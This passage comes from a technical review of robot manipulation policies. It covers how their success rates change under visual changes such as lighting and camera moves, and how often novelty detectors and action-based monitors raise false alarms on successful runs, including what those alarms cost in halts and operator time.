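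| Robot data in pretraining | Policies | Success in clean scenes | Success in random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 47–84% | 2–18% |
| About 2,000 hours | 2 | 63% | 13–18% |
| About 6,000 to 16,000 hours | 5 | 57–82% | 26–46% |
| About 37,000 hours | 1 | 67% | 68% |

These policies also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate pretraining. A cleaner test used π0.5 on two physical robots, with and without its official pretraining on robot data. The policies faced unfamiliar objects and new positions, with 30 attempts per condition. On the first robot, the pretrained version succeeded in 63.3% of attempts and the other in 20.0%. On the second, the rates were 46.7% and 33.3%. But the pretrained version was also better under familiar conditions, with 80.0% against 46.7% on the first robot, so part of its apparent robustness is greater general skill. On that robot, the changes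 reduced success by 17 percentage points for the pretrained version and 27 for the other.

Other ways of training can have equally large effects. FastWAM, which had no pretraining on robot data, completed 77.8% of the clean RoboTwin tasks and 1.9% of the random ones. Lai and colleagues then retrained it on the same clean demonstrations, but randomly altered the colours and brightness of the images and blended each image with another. Success in the random scenes rose to 48.4%, slightly above the 46.0% that π0.5 reached after training on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. E0.5, which also had no robot data in pretraining, went from 46.6% without these alterations to 79.9% with them, though it builds on a network pretrained to reconstruct 3D scenes from images.

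*ΔWAM* reports a 91.8% success rate for FastWAM in RoboTwin's random scenes, while Lai and colleagues list 1.9%. The most likely reason for the difference is that FastWAM's training in *ΔWAM* included varied scenes. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, the usual ranking is reversed. New lighting lowers FastWAM's success rate only from 91.2% to 88.8%, while the pretrained π0.5 falls from 78.4% to 49.6%.

Published scores for the same policy can also differ widely depending on how it was fine-tuned or run. A repeat run of π0 listed in *ΔWAM* reached 61.0% with moved cameras on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 13.8% in the original benchmark, although its success on the ordinary tasks was slightly lower. Its score under changed lighting rose only from 85.0% to 89.3%.

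The number of tasks a policy learns during fine-tuning seems to matter less. Fei and colleagues compared versions of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned separately on each of LIBERO's four task groups with one version fine-tuned on all four. The combined version did four points better under new lighting, but two points worse with new backgrounds and about five points worse with new layouts. Training on more tasks at similar tables adds little visual variety. Fine-tuning also makes the distinction between generalist and single-task policies less clear, because a generalist fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations from one room may have lost some of the robustness it gained in pretraining.

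Robustness on one benchmark does not reliably predict robustness on another. StarVLA, a policy pretrained without robot data, completes 93.8% of the lighting variants and 96.0% of the background variants on LIBERO-Plus, about as many as π0.5. In RoboTwin's random scenes, its success rate is 3.2%. Its success rate is also low in RoboTwin's clean scenes, at 46.5%, but this explains only part of the gap between the benchmarks. The gap may also arise because RoboTwin changes the lighting, background and clutter together, while LIBERO-Plus changes one factor at a time.

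Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. If the changes affected the policy independently, each would multiply the success rate by its own factor. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time in unchanged scenes, 88.7% under new lighting and 56.4% with a moved camera, so with both changes it would succeed about 0.887 × 0.564 / 0.971 = 52% of the time. Across the pairs they tested, with 2,000 attempts per condition, the policy consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. Real rooms rarely change in only one way, so success rates from single changes probably overstate how well policies would do there.

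### What success under a visual change proves

A policy can succeed in a changed scene because it relies on the relevant parts of the scene, or because it hardly uses the input that changed. Fei and colleagues found an example of the second with language. OpenVLA-OFT completed 79.5% of the variants with reworded instructions, but it made little use of the instructions. Its success on the LIBERO tasks about picking up different objects hardly changed when they removed the instruction entirely. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually carried out its original task.

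The same doubt applies less strongly to vision. The blackout test shows that policies need their cameras, so they are not replaying a fixed motion. But the layout results suggest that several rely on where the target usually is, as the policies in the LIBERO-VPro trials apparently did.

Newer policies still have this problem. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 completed 95.9% of tasks when the objects looked different, but 20.9% when their positions changed and 1.1% when the task itself changed. E0.5 completed 83.5%, 23.1% and 22.2%, respectively. To distinguish recognition from habit, a test needs to include some changes that should alter the robot's behaviour and some that should not.

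The reason a policy succeeds doesn't affect the false-alarm count, but it does help predict the next run. A policy that succeeds only by repeating the same motion will fail once someone moves the bowl.

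## How often do novelty detectors flag runs that succeed?

When Römer and colleagues altered the scenes in a simulator, two novelty detectors flagged 63% and 65% of successful rollouts. On a physical robot with new objects in the background, the same detectors flagged 51% and 60%. This 2026 study is the most direct evidence on false alarms because it counts them separately for each kind of change. A similar calculation from figures published by Zhu and colleagues gives 77% for a different policy and detector.

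### Six kinds of change in simulation

The simulated test used ten long LIBERO tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it. Römer and colleagues trained SmolVLA on the ordinary demonstrations with three random seeds and averaged the results. They recorded 1,800 test rollouts in LIBERO-Plus scenes, 30 for each combination of task and kind of change. They left out reworded instructions because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those attempts.

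The detectors were logpZO and RND-OE, both trained on the same demonstrations as the policy. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds as in the bowl experiment, but used 20 successful rollouts instead of ten for each task in its unaltered scene. The policy planned every 25 actions and the rollouts lasted 140 to 520 actions, so a detector had 6 to 21 chances per rollout to raise an alarm.

| Kind of change | Policy's success rate | False alarms, logpZO | False alarms, RND-OE | Catch rate, logpZO | Catch rate, RND-OE |
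|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 60% | 73% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 55% | 67% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Camera position | 34% | 68% | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| Image noise | 37% | 69% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Object layout | 64% | 50% | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 51% | 54% | 99% | 99% |

The policy succeeded 79% of the time in the unaltered scenes and less often under every change. But the false-alarm rates did not track the size of the drop in success. New lighting lowered success less than any other change except layout, yet it produced the highest false-alarm rate for logpZO and the second highest for RND-OE. A new starting pose cut success to 39%, but its false-alarm rates were among the lowest.

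The rates seem to depend more on how much of the image changes. The detectors flagged 67% to 78% of successes when lighting, background, camera position or noise changed, which affects most of the image. They flagged 50% to 57% when layout or starting pose changed, which affects smaller parts of it. This fits the earlier explanation that many small shifts across a long embedding add up to a high score. The order among the first four changes means little, however, because logpZO's false-alarm rate for lighting had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across the three trainings.

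The layout figures again mix added objects with moved targets, so only some of those false alarms come from task-irrelevant change.

### Why the catch rate is so high

The detectors caught 99% of failures but also flagged many successful runs. Balanced accuracy was 68% for logpZO and 67% for RND-OE, so the detectors did separate failures from successes to some extent.

In failed rollouts, the first alarm came on average after 13% of the task's longest rollout for logpZO and 11% for RND-OE. In a task with a limit of 520 actions, that is around action 60, within the first few planning steps. Some robots may already have been in trouble by then, but the early timing suggests that the altered scene itself raised the score.

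If so, it is less clear why about a third of the successful runs raised no alarm. The reason may be that LIBERO-Plus applies each change at several levels of severity. A slightly dimmer lamp should cause fewer failures than a very dark scene and also produce a lower novelty score, so the detectors could tell some failures from successes without detecting anything about the robot's progress. Römer and colleagues do not break down the alarms by severity, so this is a guess.

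Rollout length may also have inflated the catch rate. A successful run ends when the robot finishes, but a failed one usually continues to the step limit, which gives a detector more chances to raise an alarm. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured a median of 13 planning steps for successes and 28 for failures on a shorter set of LIBERO tasks. The number of planning steps alone separated the two perfectly.

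Even a detector that raised alarms at random would be more likely to flag a longer run. If it had a 63% chance of raising an alarm over 13 independent steps, it would have an 88% chance over 28. But in the test by Römer and colleagues, the average first alarm in a failed run came well before even the shortest run ended, so length can explain only part of the 99%.

### How many false alarms there would have been anyway

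Römer and colleagues do not report how often the two detectors flagged successful runs in unaltered LIBERO scenes, so it is impossible to say exactly how many of the false alarms the changes caused.

As a rough guide, setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of 20 calibration rollouts gives an expected false-alarm rate of at most 3 in 21, or about 14%, in unaltered scenes.

On Push-T, the block-pushing task, Römer and colleagues calibrated the detectors in the same way but did not alter the scenes. The detectors flagged 13% and 14% of successful runs, close to the calculated rate. The policy was much simpler and its embedding had only 66 numbers, so this result cannot replace the missing measurement. Still, the calculation and the Push-T result both suggest that the changes in LIBERO-Plus made false alarms four to five times as common.

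On Push-T, where nothing changed, the detectors instead missed most failures. RND-OE caught 15% of them, a rate hardly above its false-alarm rate, so its alarms carried almost no information about the outcome. For logpZO, the reported balanced accuracy of 53% implies a catch rate of about 19%. Römer and colleagues give figures that amount to false-alarm rates of 42% and 46% across all three of their test environments, but these averages include Push-T and so hide how much it differed from the altered scenes.

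All of the rates also depend on a single choice of threshold. Because the catch rate is near 99%, a higher threshold might reduce false alarms while missing few additional failures. The benefit depends on how much the scores of failed and successful runs overlap, which the published rates don't show. An operator would also need runs from altered scenes to know how far to raise the threshold.

The study introduces a competing monitor, which compares the actions of two copies of the policy. This monitor flagged 34% of successes in the same simulated rollouts. Because they were proposing a competitor, the researchers had some interest in the novelty detectors doing badly. But RND-OE is an earlier method by the same lead author, and the researchers trained both detectors with the settings their inventors published.

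SmolVLA's success rate fell by 15 to 45 percentage points under these changes, so it was less robust than the best policies in the previous section. The false-alarm rate could also be higher or lower for a more robust policy, since a lamp can change a policy's embedding without affecting its behavior.

### New objects behind a physical robot

The bowl experiment was one of three tasks in a test on a physical robot that isolates one kind of change, new objects in the background. The other two tasks were stacking a bowl on three others, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer, then closing the drawer. The arm succeeded in 85 of the 152 rollouts, which were split about evenly among the tasks.

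Römer and colleagues trained separate detectors for each task. They calibrated each detector three times, with a different set of ten successful rollouts each time, and averaged the results.

| Task | False alarms, logpZO | False alarms, RND-OE | Catch rate, logpZO | Catch rate, RND-OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 57% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 64% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Brick in drawer | 31% | 60% | 72% | 94% |
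| Average | 51% | 60% | 90% | 98% |

The false-alarm rate should be at most about 18% under the familiar conditions used for calibration. The observed rates are roughly three times that. Neither detector was consistently better. On the drawer task, logpZO raised about half as many false alarms as RND-OE but missed more than a quarter of the failures.

On some tasks, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on which ten runs were used for calibration. Across the three calibration sets, the rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for logpZO on the stacking task, and it varied as much for RND-OE on the drawer task. The test recordings and detectors stayed the same, so an operator who happened to record a different ten runs could have had many more or many fewer false alarms. On the bowl-on-plate task, the standard deviation was at most 5 points, so those rates are more reliable.

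Each task has fewer than 30 successes on average, so small differences in the table mean little. Römer and colleagues also don't report how often the same policy succeeded without the added objects. Some of the 67 failures would probably have happened without them, and an alarm in one of those runs counts as a correct detection even if the added objects triggered it.

### What happens if every unfamiliar scene stops the robot

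Zhu and colleagues tested a detector that uses only the first camera image and the instruction, before the robot moves. It averages OpenVLA's embeddings of the image patches and, separately, of the words, then joins the two averages into a list of 8,192 numbers. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability and classifies the scene as familiar or shifted.

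Unlike logpZO and RND-OE, this classifier learned from labelled examples of shifted scenes as well as familiar ones. Zhu and colleagues trained it on nine LIBERO tasks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had served as the test. It flagged 6.2% of 500 unaltered scenes. Among the 1,400 shifted ones, 200 of each kind, the rates were:

| Kind of shift | Share of scenes flagged |
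|---|---|
| Camera position | 100% |
| Robot's starting pose | 93.5% |
| Background | 91% |
| Image noise | 89% |
| Reworded instruction | 85% |
| Lighting | 72.5% |
| Object layout | 61% |

These shares include both failed and successful runs, so they are not false-alarm rates. The published failure rates provide more information about false alarms for two kinds of shift. OpenVLA failed in 77.5% of the runs with a moved camera and succeeded in the other 45. The detector flagged every run with a moved camera, including those 45, so its false-alarm rate for this shift was 100%.

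When the layout changed, the policy failed in 55 of 200 runs (27.5%). The detector flagged 122 layouts. Even if these included all 55 failures, the other 67 were successes, so the detector flagged at least 46% of the 145 successful runs.

Across all seven kinds, the paper reports that 751 of the 1,400 shifted runs succeeded and 649 failed. The detector left 216 runs unflagged, and 45 of these failed, so the other 171 succeeded. From these counts, a robot that halted on every flag would have stopped in 580 of the 751 successful runs (77%) and 604 of the 649 failed runs (93%). Zhu and colleagues did not use the flag to halt the robot.

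If the flags were unrelated to the outcome, the detector would have flagged 84.6% of successful runs and 84.6% of failed runs, the same share as for all shifted runs. The actual shares are only 8 points away, one above and one below. Part of that difference must come from the moved cameras, which the detector always flagged and which usually made OpenVLA fail.

Two features of the test limit how far the 77% applies to false alarms from visual change. The 1,400 runs include reworded instructions and new starting poses, and the published counts do not show how many of the 580 involved these changes. The detector was also trained on the same seven kinds of shift used in the test, an advantage few operators could give it.

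Zhu and colleagues compared the trained classifier with a nearest-neighbour detector that used only unaltered scenes as its reference. Given one shifted and one unaltered scene, the nearest-neighbour detector scored the shifted scene higher 82% of the time, compared with 95% for the classifier. At a similar threshold, the nearest-neighbour detector would probably miss more shifts, and it might raise fewer false alarms only because it is worse at detecting novelty.

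### Predicting failure after the flag

In Zhu and colleagues' system, VLA-Scope, a flag switches on a second stage that estimates the risk of failure while the robot works. Its inputs are the kind of shift the first stage recognised, 14 measurements of the robot's actions so far, and a compressed average of the policy's internal state since the tenth action. The action measurements include how large the movements are, how abruptly they change and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. Another logistic regression combines these inputs into a risk between 0 and 1.

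This stage was trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, so it could learn which shifts and movements tend to precede failure. Its false-alarm rate depends heavily on how alarms are counted. The table compares three rules for stopping the robot, using counts calculated from the paper's figures. The two risk-based rules apply to all 1,400 shifted runs, whether or not the first stage flagged them.

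| Rule for stopping the robot | Successful runs stopped, of 751 | Failed runs caught, of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the first stage flags the scene | 580 (77%) | 604 (93%) |
| Stop as soon as the risk reaches 0.5 during the first 60 actions | 381 (50.7%) | 542 (83.5%) |
| Check the risk once, at action 60 | 94 (12.5%) | 459 (70.7%) |

Most of the gap between the last two rules comes from the start of the rollout. The system first calculates a risk at action 10, and that risk is already 0.5 or higher in 271 (36%) of the successful runs. These make up 71% of the 381 successful runs that reach 0.5 at any point up to action 60. After ten actions there is little behaviour to judge, and many of these early warnings disappear as the robot continues. Counting only the risk at action 30, the false-alarm rate is 14%.

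Waiting until action 60 to check also has drawbacks. A typical successful run lasted 90 to 120 actions, so it is at least half finished by then, and a failing robot may already have dropped or knocked over an object. The single check also misses 190 failures, compared with 45 for the first-stage flag.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a predictor that used only the type of shift the first stage had recognised. It caught 59% of failures and flagged 25% of successes. The type of shift, such as a moved camera, predicted the outcome better than unfamiliarity alone because OpenVLA performs much better under some shifts than others. For another policy, the predictor would need new training data, including new failures.

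When the first stage classifies a scene as familiar, the second never runs, and the system gives no risk estimate. It would therefore miss the 45 unflagged failures. It would also give no estimate in most unaltered scenes, which the first stage is designed not to flag, although policies fail there too.

### Other measurements

Few other studies separate their results by the kind of visual change. Seligmann and colleagues ran their Mahalanobis detector on LIBERO-Plus with two stronger policies, but they pooled the results across all the changes. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5. This measure falls when failures are rare, so the lower figure for π0.5 doesn't prove that the detector worked less well on that policy.

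In their tests on physical robots, they set the threshold with 20 successful rollouts chosen at random from the evaluation itself and tested on the rest, so calibration and test conditions matched. With X-VLA on a drawer task, the detector flagged 7% of successes and caught 96% of failures. On a task with blocks, it flagged no successes for either policy, but it caught only 7% of failures for X-VLA and 3% for π0.5. Matching conditions kept false alarms down in both tasks but did not guarantee a useful detector. The experiment does not isolate a visual change, and an operator who moves a robot to a new room has no successful runs there to calibrate with.

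Novelty detectors can also become less accurate on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, giving them examples of failures to make the comparison fairer. On the detectors' training tasks, balanced accuracy was 67% for the Mahalanobis distance and 66% for logpZO. On other tasks it fell to 51% and 55%. Balanced accuracy does not show whether the detectors raised more false alarms or missed more failures, but at 51% an alarm barely helps predict whether a run will fail.

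The remaining study, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), tested OpenVLA with altered camera images. Covering part of the picture with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 of 100 episodes. When the colour balance was changed instead, none of 100 episodes failed, so any alarm would have been false. But the policy failed 43 times with normal colours, and it is hard to see why changing them would prevent every failure, so the result may reflect a fault in the experiment.

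Mahato and Ren tested a monitor trained on failures rather than a novelty detector. From failures under the black rectangle, it learned which patterns inside the policy tend to appear shortly before a failure. Within failed episodes from that condition, it ranked the steps just before a failure above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. With unaltered images, it still issued an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode, even though more than half of those episodes succeeded. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, so frequent warnings should be expected over a long episode even when nothing in the scene has changed.

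## What do false alarms cost in halts and requests for help?

An operator who has to respond to alarms needs to know what share of them are false, which depends on how often the robot succeeds as well as on the false-alarm rate. As a policy improves, fewer runs fail, so a larger share of the alarms comes from runs that needed no help. With the most robust policies of 2026, nearly all alarms under new lighting would probably be false.

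### The share of alarms that are false

Let s be the policy's success rate, f the monitor's false-alarm rate and d its catch rate. A share s of all runs succeeds and the monitor flags a fraction f of those, so false alarms occur in s·f of all runs. The remaining 1 − s fail and the monitor flags a fraction d of them, so correct alarms occur in (1 − s)·d of all runs. This gives:

share of alarms that are false = s·f / (s·f + (1 − s)·d)

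In the simulated lighting test by Römer and colleagues, the policy succeeded in 60% of runs. The novelty detector logpZO flagged 73% of the successes and all of the failures. It therefore flagged 83.8% of all runs, and 52% of those alarms were false. Their own monitor, which compares the actions of two copies of the policy, flagged 34% of the successes and 94% of the failures, so 35% of its alarms were false.

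The policy that *E0.5* introduces succeeded in 98.5% of the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 runs if both monitors kept the same rates with a policy that good.

| Success rate | Monitor | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | logpZO | 438 | 400 | 52% |
| 60% | Action comparison | 204 | 376 | 35% |
| 98.5% | logpZO | 719 | 15 | 98% |
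| 98.5% | Action comparison | 335 | 14 | 96% |

With the better policy, the action comparison still raises fewer than half as many false alarms as logpZO, but nearly the same share of each method's alarms is false because there are only 15 failures to detect. For half of the action comparison's alarms to be real, s·f would have to equal (1 − s)·d, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.015 × 0.94 / 0.985, or about 1.4%.

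A false-alarm rate of 1.4% is far below the 10% that engineers often aim for in calibration. Even if a 10% rate held under the new lighting, about 87% of the alarms would be false. Under the conformal rule described earlier, guaranteeing a 1.4% rate takes about 70 successful calibration runs recorded under the new lighting.

Holding f and d fixed across policies is an assumption, since Römer and colleagues did not test these monitors on E0.5. A more robust policy might have embeddings that react less to light, which would lower f. But f could also rise if a detector responded only to the scene and flagged the same 838 of every 1,000 runs whatever the policy did. With only 15 failures in those 1,000 runs, the detector would flag at least 823 of the 985 successes, or 84%.

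The 73% false-alarm rate varied between training runs, but this matters little at a success rate of 98.5%. About 98% of the alarms would also be false if the false-alarm rate were 60% or 86%.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A high share of false alarms can be acceptable if a failure is much worse than a stop. Let p be the chance that the run will fail if nothing interrupts it, K the loss from a failure and c the loss from a stop. If stopping always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile when p·K > c, or p > c/K.

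Suppose a failure costs ten minutes of staff time, for clearing up and starting again. Three possible responses to an alarm then need very different levels of evidence:

| Response | Cost | Worth it if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 5 seconds | 0.8% |
| Request for help | 1 minute | 10% |
| Full stop and reset | 5 minutes | 50% |

The chance of failure after an alarm is one minus the share of alarms that are false. With the 60% policy, the chance is 48% after a logpZO alarm, which justifies a request for help but not quite a full stop. It is 65% after an alarm from the action comparison, which is enough to justify a pause, a request for help or a full stop. With the 98.5% policy, the chances are 2% and 4% respectively, so only a pause is justified. A robot with all three responses should therefore have three thresholds on its score, the lowest for a pause and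 the highest for a full stop.

By the same figures, a monitor saves time only if the policy fails often enough. Without one, failures in 1,000 runs of the 60% policy would take up 4,000 minutes. Requesting help at every logpZO alarm would replace that with 838 minutes of operator time. For the 98.5% policy, failures would take up only 150 minutes, while answering the logpZO alarms would take 734. The action comparison would take 349 minutes, plus about nine for the failures it missed. With the better policy, either monitor would therefore take more time than it saved.

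If failures are serious enough, stopping the robot can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. For example, if a failure destroyed an instrument that took ten hours to replace, a full stop would be worthwhile at any chance of failure above 0.8%, even if 98% of alarms were false. An operator therefore can't judge a monitor by its error rates alone. The same detector may be useful in a laboratory full of glassware but useless for sorting laundry.

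### Several interruptions in one run

These calculations count each run once, but a robot that continues after an alarm can stop several times in one run. Mahato and Ren measured this with their monitor of OpenVLA's internal activity. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, during which the robot received a dummy command instead of the policy's action. At least five more steps then had to pass before another warning could begin.

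With unaltered images, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Together they took up about ten of roughly 380 steps, or 2.63% of the time, but if the robot requested help at each warning, the operator would still get more than three calls per episode.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.972, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare pre-failure steps are, was only 0.352. At most 16 steps per failed episode counted as just before a failure, so even a small error rate on the many other steps produces a lot of false warnings.

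Even the 0.972 is probably too favourable. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the monitor on episodes with the same tasks, random seed and starting simulator states. It could have done well partly by recognising situations it had already seen. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

The 3.32 warnings may not all be false alarms, because some episodes failed and Mahato and Ren do not separate the warnings by outcome. They also set the threshold on the same runs in which they counted the warnings, so the number could differ on new runs. Every episode in their colour-shift test succeeded, so that test could have isolated the false alarms, but they give no warning counts for it.

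### Recovery the robot did not need

Some robots respond to an alarm by themselves. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025), the robot tries up to three responses, from least to most disruptive. It first pauses for four or five seconds. If the camera image still looks unusual, it moves its arm by about 2 cm, and if that does not help, it moves to a new starting position and tries again. The detector measures the nearest-neighbour distance between the current image and images from normal runs.

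In one task, the robot had to reach for a door handle while the experimenters blocked its view or started it in a bad position. It failed all 20 attempts without the system and succeeded in 15 of 20 with it, so the recovery steps were clearly useful when something was wrong. But the robot also made many attempts at recovery that achieved nothing:

| Response | Times used in 20 runs | Times it worked |
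|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 |
| Nudge | 45 | 3 |
| New starting position | 42 | 9 |

Santhanam and colleagues attribute the large number of attempts to false detections, especially in images blurred by the robot's own motion. They don't report how many of the 48 pauses were unnecessary.

In a separate test, the researchers labelled 467 images by hand. Their published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 28 of the 371 normal ones, or 7.5%. The detector can check 15 images a second, and at that rate it would flag about one normal image every second.

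The benefit was smaller in a second task, where a pretrained policy called Octo put an apple-like object in a bowl. With disturbances such as a covered camera, success rose from 48% without the system to 60% with it. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the gain is three more successes. The robot paused 37 times, and three of those pauses worked.

The simple rule for stopping assumes that a stop always prevents the failure, which these results contradict. If a stop prevents the failure only with probability r, it is worthwhile when p·r·K is greater than c. In the door task, 3 of 48 pauses worked, so r is about 6%. With that value, the five-second pause from the earlier example would be worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 13%, instead of 0.8%, and even a pause would no longer be worthwhile after an alarm with the 98.5% policy. This estimate of r is pessimistic, because some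 of the 48 pauses followed false detections and had no failure to prevent.

Pausing makes sense when a hand blocks the camera, because the hand will probably move away, but a new lamp stays on. If the lamp pushed the score above the threshold, the robot would pause, nudge its arm, start again and then very likely raise the same alarm. Each of these steps counts towards the time limit, so a false alarm could cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

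### What interruptions cost an operator

How many robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the number of alarms. Suppose a run takes two minutes, and each alarm stops the robot for one minute while an operator deals with it. With the 98.5% policy and logpZO, 73% of runs would raise an alarm, and one operator could supervise at most three robots. The action comparison would raise that limit to six. If its false-alarm rate were 1.4%, the limit would be about 70. These are upper limits because they assume that two robots never need help at once.

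Being interrupted has a cost beyond the time spent helping. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, express the burden on a supervisor as

B = C · (L + I)

Here C is the expected number of times per episode that control passes from robot to person, L is the time the person loses switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes each time. Frequent short interventions can therefore be a bigger burden than a few long ones.

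They tested this with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots that had to put a ring over a peg. Between requests for help, the participants played a card-matching game that required concentration. Three methods decided when a robot should ask for help:

- SafeDAgger asks when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the one a person would take.
- LazyDAgger works similarly but sets a stricter condition for returning control to the robot, so that each intervention lasts longer. In its own tests, *LazyDAgger* (2021) reports up to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger.
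- ThriftyDAgger asks when several copies of the policy disagree about the action or when a separate estimate of the risk of failure is high.

| Method | Interventions | Actions by the person | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants using SafeDAgger intervened 2.8 times as often as those using ThriftyDAgger but took 1.3 times as many actions. If each switch counted as ten actions, SafeDAgger's burden under the formula would be about 1.8 times ThriftyDAgger's. Participants also found SafeDAgger more frustrating, and Hoque and colleagues think the frequent switching was why.

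The results were no better when participants watched all three robots all the time and decided for themselves when to step in. The robots completed 5.1 tasks, and the participants had no time for the card game.

The experiment doesn't measure the cost of false alarms directly. The methods differed in both when and how often they asked for help, and Hoque and colleagues don't report how many requests were unnecessary. The robots also used no cameras in this test. Their policies received the joint angles and the ring's position as numbers, so a change in lighting could not have affected them.

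### Limiting the number of requests

ThriftyDAgger lets the operator set a target rate for requests for help. In the peg task, the target was 1% of time steps, so Hoque and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from earlier steps. In training, disagreement between the copies triggered requests at 1.15% of steps, and the risk estimate triggered them at 0.79%.

A budget based on old scores has the same weakness as any other threshold, since a new lamp that raises every score would use it up immediately. The operator could enforce a hard limit instead, but that would not make the requests more useful. Suppose the operator accepts 50 requests per 1,000 runs from logpZO with the 98.5% policy. If those 50 were a random sample of logpZO's 734 alarms, they would include about one of the 15 failures.

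Sirius-Fleet, the system in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), combines a novelty detector with a failure predictor. An alarm prompts a person to watch the robot and take control only if necessary. The system adjusts the novelty detector's threshold to the robot's performance, making the detector less sensitive on tasks where people rarely intervene and more sensitive where they intervene often.

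This is a sensible way to respond to a rising success rate, and asking someone to watch is less disruptive than stopping the robot. But it depends on people intervening when they need to and not otherwise. The failure predictor learns from the moments before each intervention, which the system labels as failures. If an operator takes over a robot that was doing fine under a new lamp, the predictor learns to associate that harmless scene with failure. If an operator stops paying attention, interventions become rarer and the novelty detector becomes less sensitive, even though the policy has not improved.

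Counting interventions also leaves out the effort of supervision. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes an earlier system in which human intervention fell over successive rounds of training. It measured workload by the percentage of intervention, but a person still had to watch the robot constantly. Each task had only one operator, so the results provide little evidence about how people differ in when they step in.

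*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) measured workload more directly, with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. It compared a learned alert policy with alerts based on a fixed threshold and with no alerts at all. The learned policy sent fewer alerts than the threshold, and the team performed better. Participants also reported a lower workload with the learned policy than in either other condition.

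The learned policy mostly asked for help when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be able to help. These conditions correspond to p and r in the stopping rule. A novelty score estimates neither, which may be why a better score alone would not solve the problem. The comparison with no alerts suggests that well-chosen alerts can reduce an operator's workload.

### Costs that remain unmeasured

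An operator who gets about 50 alarms for every real failure may start to ignore them, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. If the operator ignored half of the alarms at random, they would help in only half of the failed runs, even if the monitor caught every failure. None of the operator studies described here tested whether people supervising robots start to ignore alarms in this way, or how many false alarms it takes.

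None of these studies measured how many unnecessary halts a harmless visual change causes when the monitor controls the robot. Römer and colleagues changed the lighting and background, but their false-alarm rates describe what the monitors would have done if they had controlled the robot. Santhanam and colleagues let the robot act on its alarms, but they tested blocked views and other disturbances that could cause failure. Hoque and colleagues measured how interruptions affect people, but did not use cameras.

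A simulator could fill part of this gap. Researchers could run each task twice from the same state under new lighting, once with the monitor able to stop the robot and once without the monitor. A halt would be unnecessary if the run without the monitor succeeded. Many policies use random noise to generate actions, so the two runs could end differently by chance, and each starting state would need several repetitions. To measure the effect on operators, researchers would also need people to answer the alarms for long enough to learn how often they are false.

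## Do monitors that watch the robot's actions raise fewer false alarms?

Action-based monitors raise fewer false alarms than novelty detectors, though they still raise many. In the simulated scenes that Römer and colleagues altered, two novelty detectors flagged 63% and 65% of successful runs, while three monitors that score the policy's planned motions flagged between 25% and 34%. But the action-based monitors missed more failures and took longer to raise an alarm.

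Monitors that watch the robot's actions rely on the idea that a visual change shouldn't alter the planned motion if it doesn't matter to the policy. In the earlier example of the brighter lamp, a policy that has learned to ignore brightness still proposes moving 10 cm towards the bowl, so the lamp doesn't affect a monitor that scores only the motion.

A policy trained on demonstrations may still respond to brightness, though. Suppose two copies of the policy are trained on the same recordings, and one learns to add 0.1 cm to the motion for every unit of brightness above 100, while the other learns to subtract 0.1 cm. Brightness in the recordings stays between 98 and 102, so both copies stay within 2 mm of the correct motion. Under the new lamp, at 110, one proposes 11 cm and the other 9 cm, when the correct motion is 10 cm. An alarm would reflect a real effect on the motion, but it could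 still be false, because a gripper that is off by 1 cm may well pick up the bowl.

### From planned motions to a score

Many current policies generate action chunks from random noise, so the same camera images can lead to different chunks. Several monitors use this variation by sampling a batch of chunks at each planning step, 32 in most of the tests below.

STAC, the monitor by Agia and colleagues, checks whether the policy sticks to its plan. A policy that predicts 30 actions and executes 15 has already planned the next 15 by the time it plans again. STAC compares the old plans for this overlapping period, x, with the new ones, y:

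STAC² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The function k measures similarity, from 1 for two identical motions toward 0 as the motions become more different. If the old and new plans have the same distribution, the terms cancel and STAC² is 0, even if half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, STAC² can approach 2.

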